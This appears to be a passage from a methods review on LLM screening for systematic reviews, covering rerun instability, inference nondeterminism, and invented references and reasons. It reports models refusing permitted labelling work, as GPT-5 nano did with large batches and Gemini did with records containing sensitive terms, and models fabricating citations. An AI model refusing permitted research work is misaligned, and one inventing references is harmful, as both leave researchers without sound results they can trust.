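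Easy records can therefore raise overall agreement and hide instability. If GPT-5.4 had also screened the 4,160 records that the gaze review's lead had removed by title, and rejected them all in both runs, agreement would have risen from 91.7% of 1,131 records to 98.2% of 5,291. Its decisions on the same 29 eligible studies would still have changed between runs.

Settings and interfaces differ between the tests too. GPT-4o's near-perfect result came from an API at temperature zero, while the gaze and joint-infection teams used chat interfaces, which gave them less control over the model. But the twelve-model study also used APIs at temperature zero and still found changes between runs.

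Batch size can affect how much a model's sensitivity varies between runs. In the stem cell test by Fagerberg and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's sensitivity barely varied over ten runs with 100 records per request, and both ends of the 95% interval for the mean rounded to 0.99. With 200 records per request, the mean was 0.88 and the interval was 0.81 to 0.95. That implies a standard deviation of about ten percentage points between runs, so a single run could have looked much better or worse than the mean. The article reports only totals, so the steady results at smaller batch sizes don't show whether the model kept the same records each time.

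None of these studies varied the criteria, the share of borderline records and the interface one at a time, so their results can't show how much each one affects a model's stability. Nor can they be used to predict how stable a model will be on a new review.

### People disagree more, but in a different way

In the gaze review, the lead and the students agreed on 72.8% of records, with a kappa of 0.45. GPT-5.4's first run agreed with the lead on 71.2% and with the students on 74.0%. The model disagreed with the human screeners about as often as they disagreed with each other, and much more often than its decisions changed between runs.

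Human agreement depends on who is screening. In the radiology test by Issaiy and colleagues, kappa was 0.79 between the two experts but only 0.38 between two of the general practitioners. Two runs of a model usually agree better than this. But the human equivalent of a rerun would be one person screening the same records again after forgetting the first decisions, and none of these studies measured that.

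In *AI-assisted evidence screening method for systematic reviews in environmental research*, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the stability of people and a model more directly, using a review of land use and bacteria in streams. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 70 expert-labelled records, then ran it 15 times at a temperature of 0.4. On a test set of 40 abstracts, its kappa with the experts' agreed decisions ranged from 0.53 to 0.84 across runs. For three individual reviewers in successive rounds of screening, kappa ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

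The team's conclusion that the model was more stable than the people rests on a comparison that favours the model. The model screened the same 40 abstracts every time with finished criteria, while the people screened different records in each round and were still revising the criteria. The model's results also varied so much between runs that a team running it once could have reported anything from moderate to almost perfect agreement with the experts.

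People and reruns also differ in which studies they miss. The table shows what happened to the 316 eligible records in the gaze review.

| Pair of screeners | Found by both | Found by only one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead and students | 212 | 98 | 6 |
| Two GPT-5.4 runs | 247 | 29 | 40 |

Each of the four screeners missed between 54 and 56 eligible records. If their misses were unrelated, any two screeners would have shared about nine or ten. The two human screenings shared only six, but the two GPT-5.4 runs shared 40. The true number for people is probably higher, because if both the lead and the students missed a study, the team could confirm it only if one of two model runs had kept it. Even so, a second run of the same model is a much weaker check than a second person.

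### A repeatable model can still be wrong

A program that rejects every record gives the same answers on every run but finds no relevant studies. In the twelve-model study, Llama 3.2 3B seems to have rejected all or nearly all records. Its accuracy was the same in all five runs, 61.1% on one review and 67.6% on the other, which is exactly what a screener would score by rejecting everything. Llama 3.3 70B, whose ratings were perfectly stable, scored 66.8% on the second review, slightly below that baseline.

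More capable models can also be consistently wrong. In both trials on the joint-infection abstracts, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 12 of the 26 records that people had sent to full-text review, a sensitivity of 46%. A team that checked only repeatability would have seen little sign of this problem.

Rerunning the query doesn't correct a mistake the model makes in most runs. Zuo and colleagues used the majority answer from 15 runs as their model's final decision. On the full-text test set, this majority rejected 7 of 18 eligible articles, although agreement between the runs was high (a multi-rater kappa of 0.78). If the model consistently applies a criterion too narrowly, every run is likely to reject the same articles.

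Rerunning the query exposes only the mistakes that change between runs. In the gaze review, the two GPT-5.4 runs missed 69 eligible records between them. Comparing the runs would have flagged the 29 records on which they disagreed. Both runs missed the other 40, so those records looked the same as correctly excluded ones.

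## Why can identical requests give different answers?

Identical requests can get different answers because the model picks words partly at random, the server's arithmetic varies slightly with its load, or the provider has changed something between requests. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the random word choice. Models that reason before answering are more affected by the first two causes, because a difference anywhere in a long text can change the verdict.

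### How temperature sets the odds

A model gives every token it could write next a score, called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. For token i with score yᵢ at temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

The sum covers all possible tokens. A temperature below 1 stretches the differences between the scores, which makes the leading token more likely.

Suppose a model can write only "include" or "exclude", and at temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The scores are then ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20 apart, and the formula becomes:

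p(include) = 0.55^(1/T) / (0.55^(1/T) + 0.45^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "include" for the borderline record is 0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025) ≈ 0.60. The table compares this record with a clear one, whose probability of "include" is 0.99 at temperature 1. The chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "include" at the temperature used.

| Temperature | Borderline record: chance of "include" | Borderline record: chance that two runs disagree | Clear record: chance that two runs disagree |
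|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 48.0% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 20.9% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 nearly eliminates disagreement on the clear record but barely changes it on the borderline one. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This would always give the same answer if identical requests always produced the same scores.

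### Why a busy server can change the answer

The scores vary because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. The sum of the same numbers can then depend on their order. With three significant digits, for example:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230 + 4 = 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,230 + 8 = 1,240

In the first line, rounding removes each 4 because it is too small. Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds 1.00012 to 1.

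One common explanation for the changing order is that a graphics chip (GPU) does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results as they finish (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes that paper's description and argues that it misses the main cause. When the company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

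According to their analysis, the order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles at once. Servers group requests from different users to work faster, and the size of the group varies with demand. The software splits up the sums differently depending on the group's size, which changes the rounding. Engineers call this group a batch too, but its requests are separate, and the model doesn't read one user's text when answering another.

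The researchers then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of group size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that group size caused the variation on that server.

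Outsiders can't run the same test on commercial models, but those models also vary at temperature zero. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, including GPT-4o, ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (a number that makes random draws repeatable). On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

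Stability depended heavily on the task. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about whether a set of directions leads back to the start, but for only 50% of college mathematics questions. The wording often changed even when the answer did not, and all ten replies matched word for word for only 46% of the directions questions. Longer replies tended to be less stable.

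### Why borderline records flip most

Rounding differences are small, so they can change the model's choice only if the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The study compared the model's preferred next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts when each text was processed alone and when texts were processed in groups of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 points (0.19%). All 62 were among the 4.3% of points where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. If those two tokens were the only options, a gap of 0.05 would give them probabilities of about 51.2% and 48.8%.

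The borderline record in the earlier example, with scores 0.20 apart, wouldn't have changed in that test, but the test used float16, which is more precise than bfloat16. In a second test of the same model, the preferred token changed at 45 points with float16, 320 with bfloat16 and none with a 32-bit format. With bfloat16, about one rounding difference in a thousand was larger than 0.375, enough to reverse a choice between tokens with probabilities of 59% and 41%. The borderline record, with its 55–45 split, could therefore occasionally get a different answer at temperature zero.

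*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. Changing the group size altered 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, and in four of the models the alternative token was always among the top three candidates. The exact rates may not apply to larger models or to screening, but the changes probably still occur mostly where the top candidates are nearly tied.

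Chance and rounding therefore most affect the same records, those with similar scores for keeping and rejecting. An abstract that omits a detail the criteria require is a likely example, because it gives grounds for either decision. An abstract on a different topic produces a much larger gap between the scores, which neither chance nor rounding is likely to overcome.

### Long reasoning before the verdict

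If a model answers with one word, two runs can differ only at that word. A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens first, usually hidden from the user, and the runs can differ at any of them. If each token had a 1% chance of changing and the chances were independent, the probability of a difference within the first 100 tokens would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Within 1,000 tokens, a difference would be almost certain. Once a token differs, the model continues from a different text. Yuan and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up over a long chain of reasoning, but measurements by Chu and colleagues point to a sudden split. The model's stored intermediate results stayed close to those of a reference run until the first different token. The deviation in one part of those results then jumped by a factor of 12 to 60 in the final layer, depending on the model.

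If an abstract doesn't mention the patients' ages, the model might write in one run that the age criterion is unmet, and in another that someone should check the full text. The first run would probably end in "exclude" and the second in "include". In both runs, the model could give its final word a probability close to 100%, because that word follows from the reasoning it has already written. A high probability for the verdict can therefore hide how close the decision was.

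Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy on mathematics problems varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and group size, all at temperature zero. On 30 contest problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, or about three problems. The standard deviation was 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length.

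Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on, and developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a similar service, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and warns that it silently ignores it for Claude Sonnet 5. A team could therefore report a temperature of zero in its methods section when the setting had no effect.

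Teams often can't see where two runs of the same request diverged. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that these models always reason but never return the original chain of thought, so developers can get either a summary of it or nothing.

A model's overall score may barely change between identical runs, even when some of its individual answers do. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5, which doesn't accept a temperature setting, wrote software test cases in three identical runs. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

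### Changes behind the same name

The model may change over weeks or months. Some model names are aliases that the provider can redirect. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". If a provider later points an alias at another model, a team's script keeps running with no sign of the switch.

Two versions of the same model can screen very differently. In the review of charging infrastructure, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 could exclude about twice as many records as the March version before it excluded a study that the review had included.

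The software between the user and the model can also change. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of its settings for how much Claude models should reason. Since then, it has passed the setting on to Claude 4.6 and newer models. A team that sent the same request before and after that date could have got different amounts of reasoning from the same model.

### What the technical remedies fix

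Each remedy deals with only some of the causes:

| Remedy | What it fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | Random draws | Rounding, the model and its interface |
| Dated model version | Switches to another version | Random draws, rounding and the interface |
| Open-weight model on the team's own computer | Changes by the provider | Random draws, and rounding if group size or hardware changes |
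| Batch-invariant computation | Rounding differences caused by server load | Random draws, the model, and rounding on a different type of GPU |

With a fixed seed, the software makes the same sequence of random draws each time. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "include" if the number is below 0.55. A draw of 0.30 then gives "include" on every run. If rounding moves the boundary from 0.550 to 0.551, the decision changes only if the draw falls between the two, which happens once in a thousand draws. A long chain of reasoning has many such boundaries, so rounding has more chances to change the output. At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, so a seed makes no difference.

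A dated version name protects against redirected aliases only while the provider still offers that version. OpenAI plans to shut down "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. A team that keeps updating a review for several years would have to change models.

A downloaded open-weight model stays the same as long as the team keeps the files. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output was identical every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty likewise found no changes when they processed each text twice, one text at a time. A team can therefore get repeatable decisions by sending one record at a time to the same machine at temperature zero, but this is slow. Common server programs such as vLLM group requests to save time, which reintroduces the rounding differences.

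A short test can miss rounding differences. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested one small model in bfloat16 and found no such differences in texts of 512 tokens. In texts of 384 tokens, rounding differences affected about 54% of points with groups of 8 or 16, but none with groups of 32. Abstracts differ in length, so a local model that gives stable answers on a few records may still give varying answers on others.

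More precise arithmetic also helps. For the small reasoning model on a larger set of mathematics problems, Yuan and colleagues found that over 90% of replies differed somewhere between the 12 setups with bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. The 32-bit format doubles the memory and time required. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept the share of differing replies below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version.

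Batch-invariant computation made all 1,000 replies about Feynman identical. It keeps the order of the sums the same whatever the group size, but it is slower. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a version for SGLang, an open-source server program. Results can still differ between types of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

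Recalculating only the near-ties takes less computation. Chu and colleagues did this for about 19% of tokens with Llama 3.1 8B and made its output fully repeatable in their tests. The reasoning model they tested had more near-ties, so they had to recalculate about half of its tokens. Teams that use a commercial model through an API depend on the provider to offer any of these methods.

Repeatable output also has a drawback for screening, because rerunning the query no longer reveals which decisions were close.

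## What do models make up when they screen?

When a model screens records from a search, it can omit records from its list of answers or add extra ones, give a reason that the abstract doesn't support, or guess whether a study meets a criterion that the abstract doesn't mention. When asked to find studies, it can also invent references. People call all four problems hallucination, but the rates they usually quote are for invented references. Researchers have measured invented references and unreadable answers fairly well, but few have checked whether the reasons a model gives for its decisions are true.

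### Invented references

Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, tested the July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. They used 11 reviews of treatments for the rotator cuff (the tendons around the shoulder), which together had included 109 studies. The models received each review's eligibility criteria but no records, and had to name randomised trials that qualified. The team checked each reference's title, first author and year, and counted the reference as hallucinated if two of the three were wrong.

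| Model | References given | Invented | In the original reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 55 (39.6%) | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 34 (28.6%) | 16 |
| Bard | 104 | 95 (91.3%) | 0 |

The invented references could look convincing. In one set of five, four titles began "Tranexamic acid for the prevention of bleeding in arthroscopic", and the papers had supposedly appeared in the journal *Arthroscopy*. Even when the GPT models named a real paper, they gave the correct DOI only 16% to 20% of the time. The study's design may have raised the rates of invented references. The team sent each prompt with and without a request for a minimum number of papers and kept the reply with more references, which could favour replies padded with invented ones.

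These rates don't predict how often a model makes something up when it screens, because Chelli's team asked the models to produce titles, authors and years from what they had learned in training. In screening, a database supplies those details, and the model only has to return a decision. If a program sends one record at a time and writes the answer in that record's row, as Guo's script did, the model can't add a study to the review.

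Models that search the web can still invent references. Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, tested ChatGPT 4.1's deep research function, which searches and reads web pages in many steps. On 6 May 2025, they asked it to search PubMed and select studies on artificial intelligence in dental implants. It reported 13 eligible articles but listed only 11, and the two it gave as the missing articles don't exist. The 11 real articles were among 23 that two people had selected, so its sensitivity was 47.8%. The search, selection and checking took 19 minutes, while the two people took 13 and 15 hours.

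Bencze and colleagues also report a specificity of 98%, which shows that the usual measures handle invented references poorly. The manual search found 101 ineligible records, and 98% of 101 is about 99. The calculation therefore seems to count the two invented articles as ineligible records that the system wrongly kept, although they were not among the 101.

*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every chat tool except OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine, gave some invented citations. Repeating the prompt made little difference to how often this happened.

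### Records lost or added in a batch

When one request contains many records, the model returns a list of decisions that may not match the records it received. Suppose a model receives 100 records, skips number 40 and lists number 100 twice, so the reply still has 100 rows. If a program matches rows to records by position, records 40 to 99 each get the decision meant for the next record. Most records are irrelevant, so a relevant record among those 60 would probably be wrongly excluded.

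Published screening tests don't report how often such errors occur. The row count that Fagerberg and colleagues used would not detect a missing record if another record was repeated.

Figalová and colleagues gave every record a permanent identifier, then looked for missing or repeated identifiers, missing decisions and malformed rows. They found no unresolved problems in the final data, but they don't report how many they fixed, and their checks weren't fully systematic. In the run with groups of 10, GPT-5.4 displayed its decisions in the chat, then copied them into spreadsheets. The team didn't compare every row with the chat, so copying errors could have counted as screening errors and may explain part of that run's lower sensitivity.

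### Answers that a program can't read

Unreadable answers are easier to count because the program fails to process them. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) tested nine models on 34 tasks labelling political texts. An answer was unusable if the program couldn't read it, or if it had the wrong structure or contained a label that wasn't allowed. When the models received one text at a time, 95 of 147,825 answers (0.064%) were unusable.

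Putting several texts in one request sometimes produced far more unusable answers. Hilbig tested two OpenAI models on ten of the tasks, sending either 10 or 20 texts per request. The table shows the share of unusable answers for four of those tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5, 10 texts | GPT-5.5, 20 texts | GPT-5.4 nano, 10 texts | GPT-5.4 nano, 20 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of protest (4 labels) | 68% | 40% | 6% | 8% |
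| Type of political violence (12 labels) | 28% | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| Tone of political adverts (3 labels) | 26% | 48% | under 5% | under 5% |
| Incivility in tweets (yes or no) | 10% | 16% | under 5% | under 5% |

The incivility task is the closest to screening because it had short instructions and a yes-or-no answer, whereas the protest task used a long codebook of definitions. On the incivility task, GPT-5.5 still gave unusable answers for one tweet in ten. The cheaper model did much better, so a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict whether it will keep to the required format. In the protest task, smaller batches didn't always reduce unusable answers.

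Pipal and colleagues found fewer failures in their tweet test. Every model except GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano gave unreadable answers at most 1.5% of the time, even with 1,000 tweets per request. GPT-5 nano sometimes refused to label large batches because it treated the request as outside its intended use, and the team had to add an instruction to prevent these refusals.

Retries can hide this problem, so a model can get a perfect format score even if a fair number of its first attempts failed. Fagerberg's program made up to four attempts at each request. If each attempt had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, all four would fail only once in 10,000 requests. At a failure rate of 68%, all four would fail about 21% of the time.

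An unreadable answer does no harm if the team keeps the paper in the review. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), which presents a system for drawing clinical recommendations from research papers, calls this a "fail-open" policy. Its system passes a paper to the next stage if the screening model returns malformed output, takes too long or refuses to answer. A program that treats anything other than "include" as an exclusion can discard relevant papers.

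### Reasons that the abstract doesn't support

A model can return a correctly formatted reason that misrepresents the abstract. In a review of how AI can generate software tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash excluded a paper on that subject after misreading it as a study of how to test AI. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* examines this case as one of 108 disagreements. The same analysis also found correct reasons followed by the wrong decision. One model often made this error with the exclusion criterion "The task studied is not a software development task", probably because of the word "not".

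Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LitAutoScreener*, came closest to measuring how often models' reasons are correct. Their tool screened 1,133 titles and abstracts for a review of the safety of vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. The researchers compared each model's reasons for exclusion with those human reviewers had recorded.

| Model | Reasons that matched |
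|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.85% |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat 2.5) | 96.47% |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1-128k) | 94.79% |

These percentages are consistent with 13, 40 and 59 mismatches among all 1,133 records. That total includes records that the reviewers kept, which had no exclusion reason to match, so agreement on the excluded records alone was probably a little lower. A mismatched reason can still be true, because the tool checked the criteria in sequence and, if a record failed several, could give a different reason from the reviewers'. Other mismatches were errors. For example, Kimi didn't recognise that a paper on virus strains at a Spanish hospital had nothing to do with vaccines, which was why reviewers had excluded it.

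The results come from one narrow question about drug safety. The team had also refined the prompts on earlier reviews, adding as examples records that the models had misclassified. The models' reasons may be less reliable with a simple prompt or with criteria that need more interpretation.

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* examined the models' reasoning on each criterion, but only for records where the models and people disagreed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* has the same limitation, so neither study could find a false reason behind a correct decision.

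In *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025), three expert reviewers rated as clear 99% of a model's explanations for including passages and 95% of its explanations for excluding them. A clear explanation can still be false, so these ratings don't show how often the model made things up.

*Bridging the computational-experimental gap* reports a check of 50 randomly chosen abstracts that a model had classified by whether they supported a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The model agreed with experts on 82% and never presented a negative or unrelated abstract as positive evidence. This is a narrower test than checking every reason, and with none found in 50 abstracts, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 6%.

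Early advice on preventing such errors is based on even less evidence. In 2023, Khraisha and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4 hallucinated less when they sent criteria separately and put fewer abstracts in each message. They used "hallucination" for any confident but inaccurate output, and reported no rate.

None of these studies scored the reasons over repeated runs. Homiar and colleagues found that GPT-4o's reasons could change between runs while its decision stayed the same, so a model may give a true reason in one run and a false one in the next.

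### When the abstract doesn't say

An abstract often leaves out information the criteria require, and a model may then guess. In the RSV review, DeepSeek excluded a trial that gave healthy adults a vaccine and then exposed them to the virus. The review required safety results, and the abstract didn't mention any. The human reviewers had kept the trial because trials usually report side effects in the full article.

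A model can also assume that a study meets a criterion. In a review of generative AI in software engineering education, one model repeatedly inferred an educational setting that neither the title nor the abstract mentioned. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* attributes 13 wrong inclusions in that review to incorrect inferences about the topic. Across its six reviews, it attributes another 13 disagreements to missing information in the abstract. In ten of these, a model excluded a paper that the human screeners had kept. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody examined how the models handled missing information when they agreed with the human screeners.

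Records with no abstract are the extreme case, because a model's decisions about them are based on little more than a title. Such records are common. In SESR-Eval, Huotala and colleagues couldn't find abstracts for 5,418 records (13.6%) and removed those records. Homiar and colleagues had no abstract for 1,151 of the 12,984 records (8.9%) in the original search for the dopamine review.

An "unclear" option helps only if the model detects that information is missing. GPT-5.4 had that option in the gaze review and still rejected 55 of the 316 eligible records in its first run, though some of those errors may have had other causes.

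### Which checks catch which problem

No single check covers all of these problems:

| Problem | Check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Records lost, repeated or added | Compare the identifiers returned with those sent | The right identifier with another record's decision |
| Unreadable answers | Accept only fixed labels, retry, then keep the record | A readable but wrong answer |
| Unsupported reasons | Require a quotation and search for it in the abstract | A real quotation that doesn't support the reason |
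| Guesses about missing information | Allow "unclear" for each criterion | A guess given as a definite answer |
| Invented references | Look up each reference in a database | A real study that doesn't qualify |

Counting rows is easy but doesn't detect when one record replaces another, so it is best combined with checking identifiers. *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), a study of school writing, describes a strict check. A model labelled sentences in batches of 30, and a program accepted a reply only if it had one row per sentence, the identifiers in their original order, the right number of fields, permitted labels and confidence scores between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the program requested the whole batch again.

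A similar check works for references. The system in *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models* writes paragraphs of review articles, then checks each paragraph's format and compares its DOIs with a list. Of 875 paragraphs, 315 (36%) passed. The other 560 failed on format, DOIs or both, so a failure doesn't always mean an invented reference.

A program can check a quotation by searching the abstract for the same words, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation. If the model has invented the quotation, the search finds nothing. Whether a real quotation supports the model's reason needs a separate check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims, uses a second model for this, though that model can also make mistakes. It sees the claim and the quotation, has to ignore outside knowledge, and decides whether the quotation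 fully supports, partly supports, doesn't support or contradicts the claim.

Quotations from the abstract can expose an unfounded claim, such as that a study took place in a school. They are least useful when a model excludes a record for missing information, such as an abstract that "doesn't report safety", since there is no sentence to quote. To prevent these exclusions, the model needs separate answers for "not met" and "not reported", and the program should exclude a record only for "not met". The team can then search the excluded records for reasons such as "not mentioned" or "no information", which show that the model answered "not met" when it should have answered "not reported".

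### Does a false reason matter if the decision is right?

A false reason for excluding a study often does no direct harm when a model is screening titles and abstracts. A study of head and neck cancer doesn't belong in a review of stem cells for heart attacks, whatever reason the model gives. But when the model is screening full texts, a false reason could end up in the published review.

False reasons also make it harder for people to check a model's work. In the pilot test of *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews*, highlighted passages and explanations cut the average review time per article from 20 minutes to under one minute. In that time, a person can check the highlighted passages but can hardly look for evidence the model overlooked.

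A false reason behind a correct decision can also be an early sign of a fault that will cost the review a study. Suppose a model excludes 100 records because their abstracts don't mention safety. Five of them are eligible, and the other 95 are ineligible for other reasons. If someone checks 20 of the 100 at random, the chance of finding none of the five eligible records is:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

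About a third of the time, the sample would contain no wrong decisions, and the exclusions would look safe. But all 20 records would show the same faulty reason, so a person who read the reasons would notice the problem and could correct the prompt.

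## Does combining runs, models and people help?

Combining screeners helps if they miss different records. In the gaze review, the review lead and GPT-5.4 together missed 9 of the 316 eligible studies, while two runs of GPT-5.4 together missed 40.

### Union, majority and unanimity

Under the union rule, a record stays in if any screener keeps it. Under the majority rule, it stays in if more than half of the screeners keep it. Under the unanimity rule, a decision stands only if all the screeners agree, and a person decides when they disagree.

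Suppose three models each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They screen 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant. The chance that all three miss a relevant record is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that at least two miss it is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| Rule | Relevant records missed | Irrelevant records kept | Abstracts left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
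| One model alone | 20 | 980 | 0 |
| Union | 0.2 | 2,656 | 0 |
| Majority | 5.6 | 274 | 0 |
| Unanimity, before the person decides | 0.2 | 10 | 2,700 |

Under both the union and unanimity rules, the models exclude only the records that every model rejects. The union rule sends the 2,700 disputed records to full-text reading, while under the unanimity rule a person reads their abstracts. Reading abstracts is much faster, but someone with the 86.6% sensitivity found in Gartlehner's trial would miss about seven of the 54 relevant records in dispute.

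A union also keeps every paper that its most lenient member wrongly includes. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, a researcher screened 445 papers for studies conducted in the software industry and kept 33. Three models kept 43 papers when all three had to vote for inclusion, but a union of two of them would have kept 228. One model had treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as evidence that the study took place there.

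### How many misses two screeners share

If two screeners miss m₁ and m₂ of N relevant records, and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about m₁ × m₂ / N of them. For the two GPT-5.4 runs in the gaze review, this gives:

55 × 54 / 316 ≈ 9.4

The table compares this prediction with the counts that Figalová and colleagues report for several pairs. The models screened the records in files of about 100. The last two columns use the union rule.

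| Pair | Missed by each | Shared misses expected | Actual shared misses | Eligible studies found | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead and students | 54, 56 | 9.6 | 6 | 310 | 647 |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 54, 55 | 9.4 | 9 | 307 | 648 |
| Review lead and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54, 51 | 8.7 | 6 | 310 | 762 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 56, 55 | 9.7 | 20 | 296 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 55, 72 | 12.5 | 21 | 295 | 820 |
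| Two GPT-5.4 runs | 55, 54 | 9.4 | 40 | 276 | 548 |

The two human screenings shared six known misses, but the true number is probably higher, because nobody checked the eligibility of the 209 records that the lead, the students, GPT-5.4's first run and Gemini 3 all rejected. If ten of those records were eligible, the human screenings would share 16 misses, compared with 13 expected by chance.

This can't explain the gap between 6 and 40, however. GPT-5.4's first run also rejected all 209 records, and its second run probably rejected most of them, so any eligible studies among them would add nearly as many shared misses to the GPT-5.4 pair. A different bias may favour the pairs that include the review lead, who alone judged whether the full texts were eligible.

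Models from different developers also miss many of the same studies. In the test on 23 Cochrane reviews, GPT-4o missed 26 of the 271 included studies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 48. By chance, both models would have missed about five of the same studies, but the published scores imply 17. Some abstracts probably leave out information that any screener would need. Sanghera and colleagues found four pairs of models that reached 100% sensitivity on all 119,695 records under the union rule, but each pair included GPT-3.5, which had reached 100% alone. The best pair correctly excluded only 41.8% of the records.

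Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. On the software engineering benchmark SESR-Eval, Huotala and colleagues found a mean agreement (AC1) of 0.864 between pairs of models, although the larger models missed between a third and more than half of the relevant records. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, models share more errors if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so two better models may be less useful as checks on each other than the two older ones they replace.

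A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best of them. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many of them shared.

### Automating only the decisions that three models share

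Hilkenmeier and colleagues tested the unanimity rule on 2,514 records from one of their own reviews, using GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Three people first screened 249 records independently. Their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.48. After they refined the criteria, their alpha on another 222 records was 0.82.

The team then revised the prompt on these 471 records, using GPT-4, until both alpha and F1 were above 0.8. This took 22 rounds. With the final prompt, all three models agreed on 402 of the records (85%). They excluded one relevant record and kept four irrelevant ones.

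The models agreed on 1,647 (81%) of the remaining 2,043 records. Gemini refused to classify 15 records that contained terms such as "incest" and "child trafficking", so people screened these and the disputed records. As a check, a research assistant also screened the 1,647 records the models agreed on. Over both sets, the models wrongly excluded 2 of 237 relevant records and wrongly kept 44 irrelevant ones.

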